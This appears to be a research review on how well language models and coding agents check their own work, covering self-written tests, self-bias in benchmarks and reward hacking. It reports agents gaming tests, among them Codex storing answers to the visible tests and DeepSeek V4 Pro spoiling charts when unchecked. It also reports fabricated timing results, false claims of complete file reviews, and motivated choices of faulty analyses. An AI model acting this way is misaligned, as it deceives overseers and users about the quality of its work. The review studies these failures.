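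Konstantinou and colleagues found no such effect in unit tests, which were about equally poor whether the faulty code appeared as the model's own reply or as outside material. This may be because a test must specify a particular result for a particular input, while a rating is an overall impression and leaves more room for leniency. The patches in Khullar and colleagues' study came from short, simple exchanges, so the size of the effect in long coding sessions is unknown.

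### Trying again with the same mistaken belief

A model that can't find its mistake might still avoid repeating it by starting over. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested this with a task that has many possible answers. Eight models had to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

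Each model produced four questions, either by writing them from scratch or by finding suitable trick questions that were not already in the test. Three language models graded the questions, and a question failed if any of them objected. The model then had to explain why its rejected questions had failed, write itself some advice, and try again. This was easier than pure self-critique, because the model knew which questions had failed.

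The share of acceptable questions rose from 23 to 44 per cent, but luck alone would produce most of that rise. If each failed question had the same 23 per cent chance on a second try, the share would reach 41 per cent (0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23). The models did slightly worse than this calculation predicts on questions they wrote from scratch (28 per cent against 31) and better on questions they searched for (60 against 49). A plain instruction to replace the failed questions worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice, and reasoning models gained no more than the others.

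When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85 per cent of the time. A few kinds of failure were so common that failures drawn at random from the mix would have matched 75 per cent of the time. The models repeated their failures about 11 percentage points more often than chance predicts. The language models that graded the attempts agreed only moderately with human graders.

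In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini proposed a riddle about lily pads that double in area every day, on the grounds that it was widely shared but not part of the test, though it is one of the test's standard questions. On its second attempt, the model proposed the same riddle with the same justification. It did check the rule against copying, but the check relied on the same false premise as the original answer, like the leap-year author's mistaken test for 1900.

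### Test sets that favour their author

The same difficulty can affect a whole test set. In *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-Generated Translation Benchmarks*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and a Claude Opus model write texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. Each model then translated all the texts into English.

The researchers ranked the translations from 1 (best) to 3. They defined a model's self-bias as its average rank when it supplied the test minus its average rank when its rivals did, so a negative number means that the model ranked higher on its own test. They also separated the effect of writing the texts from the effect of grading the translations.

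| What the model supplied | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| The grades | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Each model favoured itself in every row. In the first row, a separate program scored the translations, so the advantage came from the texts alone. Xu and colleagues conclude that writing and grading together make the bias worse. The bias was worse than with writing alone for all three models, but worse than with grading alone only for Claude. The researchers measured grading alone on different texts.

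The figures probably overstate the bias. A model that moves itself up in a ranking of three pushes its rivals down, so the rivals' rankings are too harsh a standard. If all three models favour themselves equally, this measure gives 1.5 times the true bias.

Part of the advantage seems to come from the model avoiding hard material when it writes the texts. When a model wrote each text together with an English translation, it later translated those texts better than ones it had written alone. Gemini's error score for Bemba was 8.5 for texts written alone and 2.7 for texts written with a translation. This resembles a programmer who tests a leap-year function only on years it handles correctly.

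However, the bias remained when the models wrote no translations, and making the texts more varied reduced it. A model that can produce only a narrow, repetitive kind of Bemba will test only that kind, whether or not it predicts that it will do well. The results show that models write tests that suit them, but not that they choose those tests in order to pass.

### What makes a second look useful

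New evidence most directly helps a model find its own errors. In 2023, GPT-3.5 improved when it was told which answers were wrong, and got worse when it had to judge for itself. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports a similar split in four small open models. They rarely noticed their errors while reasoning, but inserting expressions of doubt into their reasoning did steer them away from wrong paths. They also had trouble correcting errors, and solved fewer than 40 per cent of the problems even with the error located.

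A model can stop being lenient toward its own work when it reviews that work in a fresh conversation, even without new evidence. GPT-5 regained its ability to tell good patches from bad when it reviewed its own patches this way. The benefit was less certain in *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), which had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in code, documents and scripts. Reviewing in a fresh session worked clearly better than reviewing twice in the original session, but its small advantage over reviewing once in the original session could have been chance. The fresh review and the single review each found fewer than 30% of the errors.

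The largest gains without outside help came on tasks with a concrete criterion for checking answers. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five newer models take a second look at several kinds of problem. In one, SAT, the model must make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. The table shows the results for Claude Haiku 4.5.

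| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers made right (% of all) | Right answers made wrong (% of all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Hard reasoning problems, open answers | 28.8% | 31.9% | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Hard reasoning problems, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| Expert-level exam, multiple choice | 11.0% | 13.5% | 11.0 | 8.5 |

On the multiple-choice reasoning problems, the model changed many answers but its accuracy did not improve, as with the older models in 2023. On SAT, it corrected most of its errors and changed no right answers to wrong ones. Across all five models, a second look corrected about two thirds of the SAT errors on average and never changed more than 2.1 per cent of answers from right to wrong.

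The prompts differed between tasks, which could explain part of the contrast. But the reasoning problems all used the same procedure, and models still tended to gain more on the kinds of problem that other language models had judged easier to verify.

A clear rule is not enough if applying it depends on a belief that may be wrong. o4-mini was clearly told not to copy the test's questions, but it copied the same riddle twice. Weatherhead and colleagues point out that models can list the test's original questions when asked. If o4-mini had written out that list and compared its riddle with each entry, it would probably have noticed that the lily pad riddle was already on the test.

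## Do the tests and sanity checks that agents run improve their work?

A coding agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, running commands and reading the output before deciding what to do next. It can therefore run its program and see what happens, instead of only rereading it. Even a weak test can catch a crash or a typing error. But in a study of 5,000 runs, prompts that encouraged or discouraged writing test files made little difference to how many problems the agents solved.

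### Agents with and without test files

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. An issue describes a problem with the software, and the agent solves it if its patch passes the benchmark's own tests. The standard prompt recommended testing edge cases but let the agent decide whether and how to do so.

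| Model | Issues on which it wrote a test file | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

The three models that wrote test files most often solved the fewest issues, but that may be because they are weaker at programming. Comparing each model's solved issues with its unsolved ones avoids this problem, and shows little difference in how often the model wrote test files. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote them on 85 per cent of the issues it solved and 80 per cent of those it didn't.

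The researchers then changed the prompt for four of the models. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any. GPT-5.2 started writing test files on 93 per cent of the issues and solved 359 of the 500, as many as before. Gemini solved 5 fewer, Kimi 13 fewer and DeepSeek 9 fewer. None of these differences was statistically significant.

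The results don't rule out a modest benefit from writing tests. Kimi and DeepSeek both solved slightly fewer issues when they had to stop writing test files. Between them they lost 113 issues they had solved before and gained 91, a difference that could be chance. For Kimi, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. They also used less computing, since Kimi read 49 per cent fewer tokens and DeepSeek 33 per cent fewer.

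The experiment measured the value of writing new test files, which is only one part of testing. An agent that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests or do quick checks at the command line, and GPT-5.2 may have done a lot of this. Each model attempted each issue only once per prompt, and some software versions differed between the two sets of runs. The researchers also didn't check whether individual tests were correct, so the effects of useful and misleading tests may have cancelled out. With the new prompt, GPT-5.2 solved 27 issues it had missed before and missed 27 it had solved, though two runs with the same prompt would probably differ somewhat too.

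Many of the "tests" also served to show what the program did. An assertion compares a result with an expected one and fails if they differ, while a print statement only displays the result. The test files from the five models that regularly wrote them contained 44,196 print statements that displayed values and 8,796 assertions, or about five to one. For the leap-year function, a print statement would display "yes" for 1900 without failing, so the agent would have to notice that the answer is wrong.

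### When the failing test is wrong

An agent that trusts a wrong assertion may break a correct program. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, had four models write a program from a description, along with ten tests. If the program failed any test, the model revised it, for up to two rounds. In one version of the experiment, the model was told only that its program was wrong, while in the other it also received the test's input, the expected result and the program's actual output.

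The table shows the percentage of basic programming problems that each model solved, first without any revision and then after two rounds.

| Model | First program | Correct tests, with details | Own tests, verdict only | Own tests, with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 67.1 |
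| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 79.3 | 75.6 |

All four models improved with correct tests and got worse with tests they had written themselves. Details of the failures helped when the tests were correct but hurt when the models had written them, probably because a model can change its program to match a specific wrong answer. For example, if a correct leap-year function fails a mistaken test that 2000 is not a leap year, the model might change the function to reject every century year.

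About 89 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tests had the correct expected result, but only 57 per cent of its test suites were correct throughout. So out of 100 problems, about 43 had a suite with at least one wrong expected result, while only 11 had a wrong program. At least 32 correct programs would therefore have failed a wrong test, even if all 11 wrong programs were among those 43 problems. This made a failure about three times as likely to be a false alarm as a sign of a real fault. The model's score fell by only about 10 points, so it must have left most of those correct programs working.

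If the wrong answers had been spread randomly across the tests, only about 32 per cent of the suites would have been entirely correct. Instead, the errors clustered in certain problems, as one would expect if the model had misunderstood those tasks.

False alarms matter less when the first program is usually wrong. On harder problems from programming competitions, GPT-4o's first program was right 46.0 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.1 per cent after two rounds in which the model used its own tests and was told only whether the program had passed. These models date from 2024, and newer ones write both better tests and better programs. When programs are more reliable, tests must also be more reliable for a failed test to be good evidence of a fault.

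Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried a method that needs no expected result. A tool ran the program on a test input and recorded the values of its variables after each block of code. The model looked through this record for a step that had gone wrong, without learning whether the final output matched the test. The researchers report improvements on both basic and competition problems. The method doesn't help if the model has misunderstood the task, but it prevents a careless slip in working out a test's expected result from misdirecting the repair. Print statements can work in the same way, so agents that prefer them to assertions may be losing less than it seems.

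### What agents' tests catch

Tests can also be useful after the agent has finished, because they stay in the project and help catch later mistakes. The evidence on this benefit is more favourable to agents.

In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (2026), Pasternak, Langley and colleagues at the company Code Metal removed the tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and asked three coding agents to write new ones. They measured each suite's mutation score, the share of planted faults it detected. They also replaced every function with a version that did nothing and counted the tests that still passed, which they called vacuous. A language model listed edge cases for each project and judged which ones the tests covered.

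| Who wrote the tests | Mutation score | Vacuous tests | Edge cases covered | Lines of code covered per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 82% | 13.5% | 89% | 2.2 |
| Cursor (Grok 4.6) | 78% | 12.3% | 84% | 3.7 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72% | 8.1% | 72% | 11.6 |
| The projects' developers | 63% | 10.7% | 46% | 8.5 |

All three agents' tests detected more planted faults than the developers' tests did, and on average they were vacuous about as often. The agents did better partly because they wrote more tests, although Codex also covered more code per test than the developers did. The agents' lead was smaller on larger projects, where Codex did about as well as the developers.

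These projects had passed all their developers' tests before the experiment, so their code was probably mostly correct. A high mutation score on such code shows that the tests would detect a new fault, but doesn't show that they would detect an existing one. The researchers looked for signs of tests missing existing faults in the records of 675 further Codex runs. They found that in 11 per cent of these runs, Codex had kept a faulty expected result or weakened a check until it no longer tested what it should. In some of these cases, Codex had recognised that the program's behaviour was wrong but still wrote a test that preserved it.

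Agents also did well when they wrote tests alongside their patches. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, analysed 6,728 successful patches that 18 models wrote for SWE-bench Verified issues, and planted 1,962 faults in the code of some of them. The agents' new tests caught 68 per cent of these faults. The existing tests in the same files caught 46 per cent, though developers had written those before the patches existed. The benchmark's tests caught 77 per cent, but missed 102 faults that the agents' tests caught.

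All the patches in this study worked, so the study can't show how often an agent's tests pass when a patch doesn't work. The order in which the agents worked gives some reason for concern. An agent that writes a test before the repair can watch it fail and then pass, but among the patches with tests, 52 per cent had tests written only after the last necessary change to the code. In another 31 per cent, the agent wrote its first tests in the same step as that change, and in 17 per cent it wrote at least one test earlier. Only 9 per cent of the records showed a test failing before the repair and passing after it.

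A test written after the repair may still detect the fault, but the agent hasn't confirmed that it does. The timing figures also leave out temporary scripts that agents deleted, and some agents may have used these to reproduce the problem first. The order of testing and repair varied widely between models. GPT-6 Astra wrote a test before the repair in 63 per cent of its patches with tests, and in 38 per cent a test it ran went from failing to passing. For Claude Opus 5.5, which solved slightly more issues, the figures were 8 and 0.5 per cent.

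Goel and colleagues also used the agents' tests to trim unnecessary code from 2,495 patches. They removed one piece at a time and left it out if the agent's tests still passed. About 13 per cent of the patches stopped working, so the tests had often missed behaviour that the patch needed. That 13 per cent is about a third of the patches that trimming could have damaged, because more than half of the 2,495 had only one piece of code, which the researchers always kept.

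In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests made with and without agents, using 114,134 pull requests from 391 Java projects. For changes of the same size in the same project, the odds that a pull request changed any tests were 1.65 times as high when an agent had taken part. Tests that agents helped to add were more likely than other tests to check a result, and covered the changed code about as well. But pull requests with agents were less likely to modify or delete existing tests.

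### Tests that pass without checking much

If old tests are left alone when the code changes, they can keep passing after they have stopped checking the behaviour that matters. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from jsoup, a Java library that reads and formats web pages. The developers changed where the library puts line breaks. One test removed all line breaks before comparing its results, so it still passed after the change and could not detect a mistake in the new line breaks. The developers rewrote it to compare the formatted text directly.

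The researchers collected 314 code changes like this one, after which developers had updated the tests. They gave seven combinations of agent and model the changed code with the old tests and asked them to update the tests. On average, the agents edited 68 per cent of the tests that the change had broken, but only 42 per cent of those that still passed but that the developers had revised. The agents had less information in the second case because no error message pointed to the outdated tests, although the instructions warned them that passing tests were not enough. Some of the developers' revisions may have been optional, so leaving a test unchanged was not necessarily a mistake.

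Agents seem to neglect old code in a similar way when a task has several stages. In *FeatureArc*, a 2026 benchmark, ten coding agents built features in up to ten stages without any outside test results. *FeatureArc* reports that the agents missed the earlier error about 95 per cent of the time in stages that followed a failure, and that their own tests rarely covered earlier stages.

A test can also pass too easily when part of the system is replaced. Programmers often use a mock, a stand-in for a real component such as a database or a payment service, so that a test runs quickly and gives the same result every time. The test shows only that the program works with the mock. If an agent misunderstands how the payment service responds, it may build the same mistake into both the program and the mock.

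Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined 1.2 million code changes from 2025. Mocks were added in 36 per cent of the test changes that agents made or helped to make, compared with 26 per cent of other test changes. They counted mocks, not the faults that mocks let through, and many mocks are sensible. The difference could also partly reflect the kinds of project and task that people give to agents.

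### Sanity checks in data analysis and research

In data analysis there is often no test to run, and an agent has to decide whether a result makes sense. There is much less evidence on these judgments than on software tests, and hardly any on which sanity checks agents choose to run or skip.

*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) followed 106 agents built on nine models and found that they looked at the data before choosing a rule for analysing them on 76 per cent of tasks. Looking first is a sensible way to find missing or impossible values, but it also gives an agent the chance to pick a rule that produces a welcome answer. We can't tell from the count alone which of these the agents were doing.

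Researchers have also applied their own checks to agents' conclusions. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) applied two checks on 11 datasets. The first tested whether agents reliably answered yes to the research question, and the second tested whether their answers differed from those they gave when the data were noise. The agents' conclusions passed both checks on five datasets and failed both on another five, where there may have been little to find. On the last dataset, the agents reliably answered yes, but their answers were hard to distinguish from the ones they gave for noise. The second check can count against a conclusion in a way that rerunning the same analysis cannot, because an agent that finds an effect in any data will fail it.

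An agent may also think of the right objection and then dismiss it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro that declared a hypothesis refuted because no method scored above 85 per cent on data the agent had simulated. The agent acknowledged that its data might be harder than real data, but dismissed this possibility for irrelevant reasons. An earlier, easier version of the simulation had produced a score of 100 per cent. The evaluators labelled this confirmation bias, though it is one case and the agent's motive is hard to establish from its records.

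Experiments can test more directly whether agents question unwelcome results more than welcome ones. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told agents to hold opposing beliefs, and the agents often drew opposing conclusions from the same data. This shows that agents can analyse data in a biased way, but not that they do so without such instructions. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) instead relied on beliefs that the models already had.

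In Yang's main experiment, four agents analysed 20,000 invented medical records to find out whether a suspected cause, either alcohol or COVID-19 vaccination, led to throat cancer. The numbers were the same in both cases. All four models had already rated alcohol as the more likely cause. The data contained a real harmful effect, which the agents could find by adjusting for age, earlier illnesses and similar factors. The records also listed follow-up visits and medication. These came after the exposure and could result from it, so adjusting for them was a mistake that hid part of the effect.

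Yang also created a second kind of dataset, in which the exposure was harmless but the same faulty adjustment made it look harmful. The table shows how many more commands the agents ran, on average, after first doing the correct analysis, and how often they chose the faulty analysis as their final answer. Each cell gives the result for alcohol first, then vaccination.

| Agent | Further commands, real harm | Chose faulty analysis, real harm | Further commands, no harm | Chose faulty analysis, no harm |
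|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.1 / 4.5 | 6% / 66% | 1.7 / 1.5 | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16.0 / 19.2 | 0% / 8% | 17.6 / 14.2 | 12% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.9 / 4.2 | 40% / 72% | 3.7 / 3.2 | 20% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 / 5.2 | 0% / 0% | 4.8 / 5.1 | 0% / 0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 kept working about four times as long when the correct analysis showed that vaccination caused cancer as when it showed that alcohol did, and in the vaccination case it usually settled on the faulty analysis. It never chose the faulty analysis when the correct one showed that vaccination did not cause cancer. GLM-5.2 behaved similarly, Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the same pattern to a smaller degree, and GPT-5.6 Sol hardly showed it.

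Some of this scepticism is reasonable. A claim that a vaccine causes throat cancer needs more evidence than the same claim about alcohol, and a careful analyst would look for mistakes before reporting it. But an analyst can report the correct estimate and add that it is hard to believe, without switching to a worse method. Three of the four agents adjusted for follow-up visits in the vaccination data only when doing so made the harm look smaller. The agents might have thought that these visits mean something different for vaccines than for alcohol, but then they should have adjusted for them equally often whether or not it made the harm look smaller.

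Yang calls this "suggestive evidence" of motivated reasoning. The extra searching was much clearer when the harm was real than when there was none. The overall pattern was also weaker in two other tasks, on election fraud and military forecasts. The data were synthetic and designed to allow several analyses that looked defensible, so real datasets may give agents fewer to choose from.

Clearer instructions reduced the difference but did not remove it. With the original prompt, GLM-5.2 concluded that the vaccine was harmful in 12 per cent of runs, compared with 100 per cent for alcohol. The vaccine figure rose to 28 per cent when the prompt specified the total effect, and to 46 per cent when it also stated that the visits and medication came after the exposure. GPT-5.6 Sol did not need these clarifications on this task. Its records show that it often settled on one rule for the analysis and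 kept to it regardless of the intermediate results.

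## What happens when a model is rewarded for passing checks it wrote?

A model rewarded for passing its own tests can increase its reward by improving its code or by making the tests easier. If easier tests are the quicker way to a high score, training will strengthen the model's tendency to write them. This claim rests mainly on argument. There is much more direct evidence that models game checks supplied by others.

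### Why easy tests pay

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. For programming tasks, the score usually depends on the share of tests the code passes. Suppose a model writes both a leap-year function and one test for it, and its reward is 1 if the function passes and 0 if it fails.

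| | Easy test: 2024 is a leap year | Searching test: 1900 is not a leap year |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty function (divisible by 4) | 1 | 0 |
| Correct function | 1 | 1 |

The model earns the full reward with an easy test whether or not its function is correct, but with a thorough test only if the function is correct. Choosing the easy test therefore never lowers its reward, and raises it whenever the function is wrong.

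Let c be the chance that the function is correct and e the chance that the test is easy, and suppose that the two are independent. The model misses the reward only when a faulty function meets a searching test, so its average reward is

1 − (1 − c)(1 − e)

If 60 per cent of a model's functions are correct and half its tests are so easy that incorrect functions pass them, its average reward is 0.8. The model could raise this to 0.9 by getting 80 per cent of its functions right, or by making 75 per cent of its tests easy. If it made all its tests easy, the average would be 1 with no improvement in the code.

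Improving the code also raises the reward less as easy tests become more common. Getting ten more functions right in every hundred adds five rewards when half the tests are easy, but only one when nine in ten are. Easy tests raise the reward most on tasks where the model's code is worst, which are also the tasks where thorough tests would be most useful.

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If a model makes eight attempts and writes the same faulty function each time, but tests 2024 in four of them and 1900 in the other four, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The attempts that test 2024 score +1 and those that test 1900 score −1. Training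 then makes the model less likely to test 1900, the only one of the two years that could expose the fault. Once all eight attempts test 2024, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing more from the task.

The model doesn't need to understand what it is doing for any of this to happen. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, and a model can learn to do it by repeating whatever scored well. The same process would reinforce a fault-enforcing test. With the test "1900 is a leap year", the model earns the full reward if the function is faulty and loses it if the function is correct.

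### One model as coder and tester

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, report that a model rewarded both for writing code and for testing it learns to write easy tests, a problem they call self-collusion. They describe a dilemma in training one model for both roles. If the model sees the code when it writes the tests, it can pick tests that this code will pass. Even if training penalises weak tests, the reward for passing code can make up for the penalty. If the model sees only the task description, it can't fit its tests to the code, but the tests will be generic and miss faults specific to that program. The researchers instead train two separate models with opposing rewards.

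Hiding the code mainly stops the model from copying the function's wrong answers into its tests. The model still has an incentive to write easy tests. Almost any leap-year function gets 2024 right, so a model can safely test that year without seeing the function.

Tests written without seeing the code are not necessarily worse. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, they caught more faults than tests written after the faulty code. But nobody had trained those models specifically to find faults in code they could see, and a model with that training might make better use of the code.

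Using one model to write both code and tests is also not enough to cause collusion, which depends on what the tests are rewarded for. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to do both with a method called CURE. They graded its code with trusted tests from outside and rewarded its own tests for distinguishing correct programs from wrong ones, so a test that every program passed earned no reward.

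They also warn against a simpler reward, given for any test that all the correct programs pass, as they should if the test is valid. A model would almost certainly get this reward for testing that 2024 is a leap year, but would get it for a test of 1900 only if it worked out the right answer. A model trained this way would learn to write trivial tests even if its own code didn't benefit from them.

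Both papers support these claims mainly with reasoning. For self-collusion, Wang, Yan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, which found that models could progress from simple forms of gaming to severe ones. That study did not train one model as both coder and tester. *Code-A1* includes a comparison with a single model in both roles, but the researchers hid the code from it when it wrote tests, to prevent gaming. The comparison therefore can't show how often a model that saw the code would have colluded.

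The argument is still fairly convincing, because it depends on little more than training reinforcing whatever scores well. But it doesn't establish how quickly or how much the tests would get worse. A model that already writes correct code for most of its training tasks would gain little from easy tests.

### Fitting the code to somebody else's tests

When somebody else supplies the tests, a model can't choose easier ones, but it can write code that passes them without doing the whole job. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far this happens in 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to an entire operating system. The agents received a specification and a set of visible tests, which they could run as often as they liked. The researchers then ran a second, hidden set of tests and defined the gap as

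gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The visible tests check each feature separately, while the hidden ones combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, separate visible tests might cover joining two tables, grouping the rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test might use all three in one query. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find the columns that the join had added.

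Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so only the hidden tests clearly distinguished good programs from bad ones. Weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, though even the strongest models had some gap. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points when running Claude Opus 4.6.

The gap also tended to grow with the size of the task, measured by the length of a working reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. In a fitted trend, the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it doesn't reliably predict the gap on a particular task.

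The most blatant case came from a task to build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's agent Codex produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. The table passed 97 per cent of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search program managing the run kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. No training took place, but choosing the attempt with the best score favoured gaming the tests, much as a reward would.

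Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" broadly, to cover the whole gap. When they sorted the programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the features worked separately but not together, or the program mishandled unusual cases. An honest programmer who tested one feature at a time could make the same mistakes.

Some of the gap also seems to reflect a lack of ability. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap for the compiler rose by 25 points and several others hardly changed. The gap is a good measure of how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality, but it doesn't show why they do.

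*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats reward hacking as one kind of false positive, which is a wrong solution that passes the tests. Ordinary false positives arise because the tests leave something out, whereas in reward hacking the agent actively exploits a weakness, for example by finding a copy of the official solution. Both raise P(pass | wrong), the chance that wrong code passes. Better tests can reduce ordinary false positives, but an agent that looks for ways around the tests may find new ones.

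The Qwen Team developed these ideas while training its own models. With a filter for poor tasks and a monitor that tracked how agents reached their solutions, the share of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent across three benchmarks, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. Before these changes, hacking accounted for a large part of the apparent success.

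Checks inside the program are vulnerable too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes reasoning in which an OpenAI model, during training, considers removing the contents of a verification step so that it would approve anything. This is close to what the theory of self-collusion predicts, since a model that can rewrite a check can make it trivially easy to pass.

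Some evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning makes such behaviour more common. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning was associated with a rise in the exploit rate from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent. These exploits targeted tasks and checks designed by people, not the model, so they are only indirect evidence about self-written tests.

### Telling bias from gaming

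A weak test looks the same whether its author was careless, mistaken or dishonest. One way to distinguish these explanations is to change the author's circumstances and see whether the tests improve.

| Why the tests miss the fault | A change that should help |
|---|---|
| The author picks inputs that seem sure to pass | Someone else supplies the inputs, such as 1900 |
| The author copies expected results from the code | The author works without seeing the code |
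| The author is gaming the check | The author learns that a stronger, independent check will follow |

The second of these has the most support, from the unit-test studies that hid the faulty code. The third is harder to interpret, because an honest but careless author may also try harder when expecting an inspection. Experiments published in August 2026 tried versions of the third on models that claimed success they hadn't earned, though others had supplied the checks.

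In one experiment, researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, to make a program draw charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked, and to submit its work only if it succeeded. The model could see that the automatic test for speed and appearance was temporarily switched off. In one run, it met the time limit by spoiling the charts, noted in its reasoning that nothing would catch this, and submitted the work.

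The researchers then replayed the run many times from just before that decision. The cheating disappeared when they told the model that the test was back on, but telling it only that the test was still off had at most a small effect. The model's belief about being checked therefore helped cause the cheating, which is good evidence of gaming. This kind of cheating appeared in only two of 77 runs.

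In another run of the same task, the computer was under heavy load and the timings ranged from 164 to 811 milliseconds, all above the 150-millisecond target. The model reasonably concluded that the timings were unreliable. It then measured one part of the work at about 129 milliseconds, guessed that the rest would take about 20, and decided that the total of 149 met the target. It submitted the work as a success.

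This looks much more like confirmation bias. The model dismissed the unfavourable measurements as noise and accepted a rough estimate that came out one millisecond under the limit. Telling the model that the test was back on did not make it less likely to submit its work. It submitted in 55 of 57 replays with that message and 73 of 96 without it.

That doesn't prove that the model believed it had succeeded. In its reasoning, it often planned to submit the work, see whether it passed the test, and make changes if it didn't. With the test switched on, submitting was a sensible way to get a reliable measurement. The model also made up results from the official timing program in 38 of 100 replays of its final report. Even if it had talked itself into believing that its code was fast enough, that wouldn't explain why it reported measurements it never obtained.

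A different model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave clearer signs of recognizing that it had bypassed a check. Its task was to add a check that would block faulty code and to make sure its own work passed. The researchers then offered it a choice between a superficial review and one that would run the check again. It almost always chose the superficial review when it had bypassed the check, and always chose the thorough one when it had done the work properly. If it had mistaken its bypass for sound work, it would have had no reason to avoid the thorough review.

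Rewards can also affect a model that recognises a bad test. The researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Pro six tests for a function that identifies prime numbers, one of which wrongly listed 7 as not prime. The model usually recognised the mistake. It was still more likely to write code that gave the wrong answer for 7 when it was rewarded only for passing all six tests than when it received part of the reward for each test it passed, and confusion about prime numbers can't explain that difference.

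A model's written reasoning can help explain why it behaved as it did, but it is not decisive. According to Rogero, Thaman found that 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit justification, which suggests that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. But a model could behave the same way without such reasoning. If training has rewarded easy tests for long enough, the model may write them out of habit. This would look like bias, even though a badly designed reward had caused it.

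### Claiming checks that never took place

A model can also skip a check and report that it ran it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Tosato (2026) avoided the question of motive by comparing agents' reports with records of their actions. For example, an agent overclaims if it says it read a file it never opened. Tosato asked 12 models to review collections of files, some of which contained planted defects.

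In 67.9 per cent of runs, the agent did not read every file it was supposed to review. In 80.4 per cent of these incomplete runs, or about 55 per cent of all runs, its final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. Across models, the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59 to 96 per cent. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read everything.

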